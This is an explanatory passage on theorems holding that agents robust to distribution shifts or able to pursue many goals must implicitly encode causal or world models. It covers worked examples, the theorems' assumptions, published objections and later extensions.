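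The proof recovers these probabilities from the points at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose an agent scores 1 for correctly predicting whether a patient has a fever, and we want to know the probability $p$ that an infection causes one. We tell the agent that the patient gets the infection with probability $q$, and that otherwise a drug prevents any fever. The probability of fever is then $qp$, so the best prediction switches from "no fever" to "fever" when $qp = 0.5$. If the agent switches at $q = 0.625$, then $p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8$.

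An agent with some regret may switch slightly too early or too late. If its regret is at most 0.02, it can switch anywhere between 0.6125 and 0.6375, which gives an estimate of $p$ between 0.784 and 0.816. In general, when regret is small, the error in the model grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

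The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must do well under changes to every variable in the environment, including random mixtures of changes, and the best decision must depend on the environment. The theorem also excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects only the spread of the outcomes and not their average. The agent's decision must not affect the outcome by changing the environment, which rules out most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment.

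*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* objects that the theorem's agent is told exactly which change has occurred, while a real agent must infer this from its sensors. One of the original authors replied that adapting to an unknown change is harder, so an agent that can do it must know at least as much as the theorem's agent. The reply is correct, but such an agent may not exist, because inputs alone can't reveal some changes, such as swapped labels.

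The summary's other objection is that the theorem is about the agent's behaviour, not its internal workings. A researcher chooses the variables, questions the agent and reconstructs a causal model from the answers. This doesn't show that the agent stores such a model or uses it to plan. Similarly, a utility function can often describe a person's choices even if the person never calculates it.

The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly an agent recovers, since it concerns agents that do well without retraining. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) studied recovery speed for pairs of variables in which one causes the other. A causal model adapted much faster when the shift changed the cause, because it then had to relearn only how often each value of the cause occurs, while its rule for the effect stayed valid.

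A causal model also does not give an agent the right goal. An agent can use the same model to pursue any objective that depends on the model's variables, so better causal knowledge could make an agent with the wrong goal more effective.

A related theorem concerns new goals instead of new environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider goals with up to $n$ successive parts. If an agent's chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, its policy determines the probability $P$ of each transition between states with an error of at most

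$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, the error is at most 0.075. In tests with 20 states, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. An agent that optimizes only for the next step doesn't need such a model.

Two papers relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose actions partly at random. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires the agent's regret to be low only on average over a set of test goals.

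For fully observed environments, Richens and colleagues and Nayebi both assume that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes irreversible accidents. Nayebi adds that such a theorem can't guarantee that an agent will learn distinctions its goals never test. A robot trained in a simulator that resets after every fall could therefore learn an accurate model of the simulator, where falling down the stairs only returns the robot to the start.
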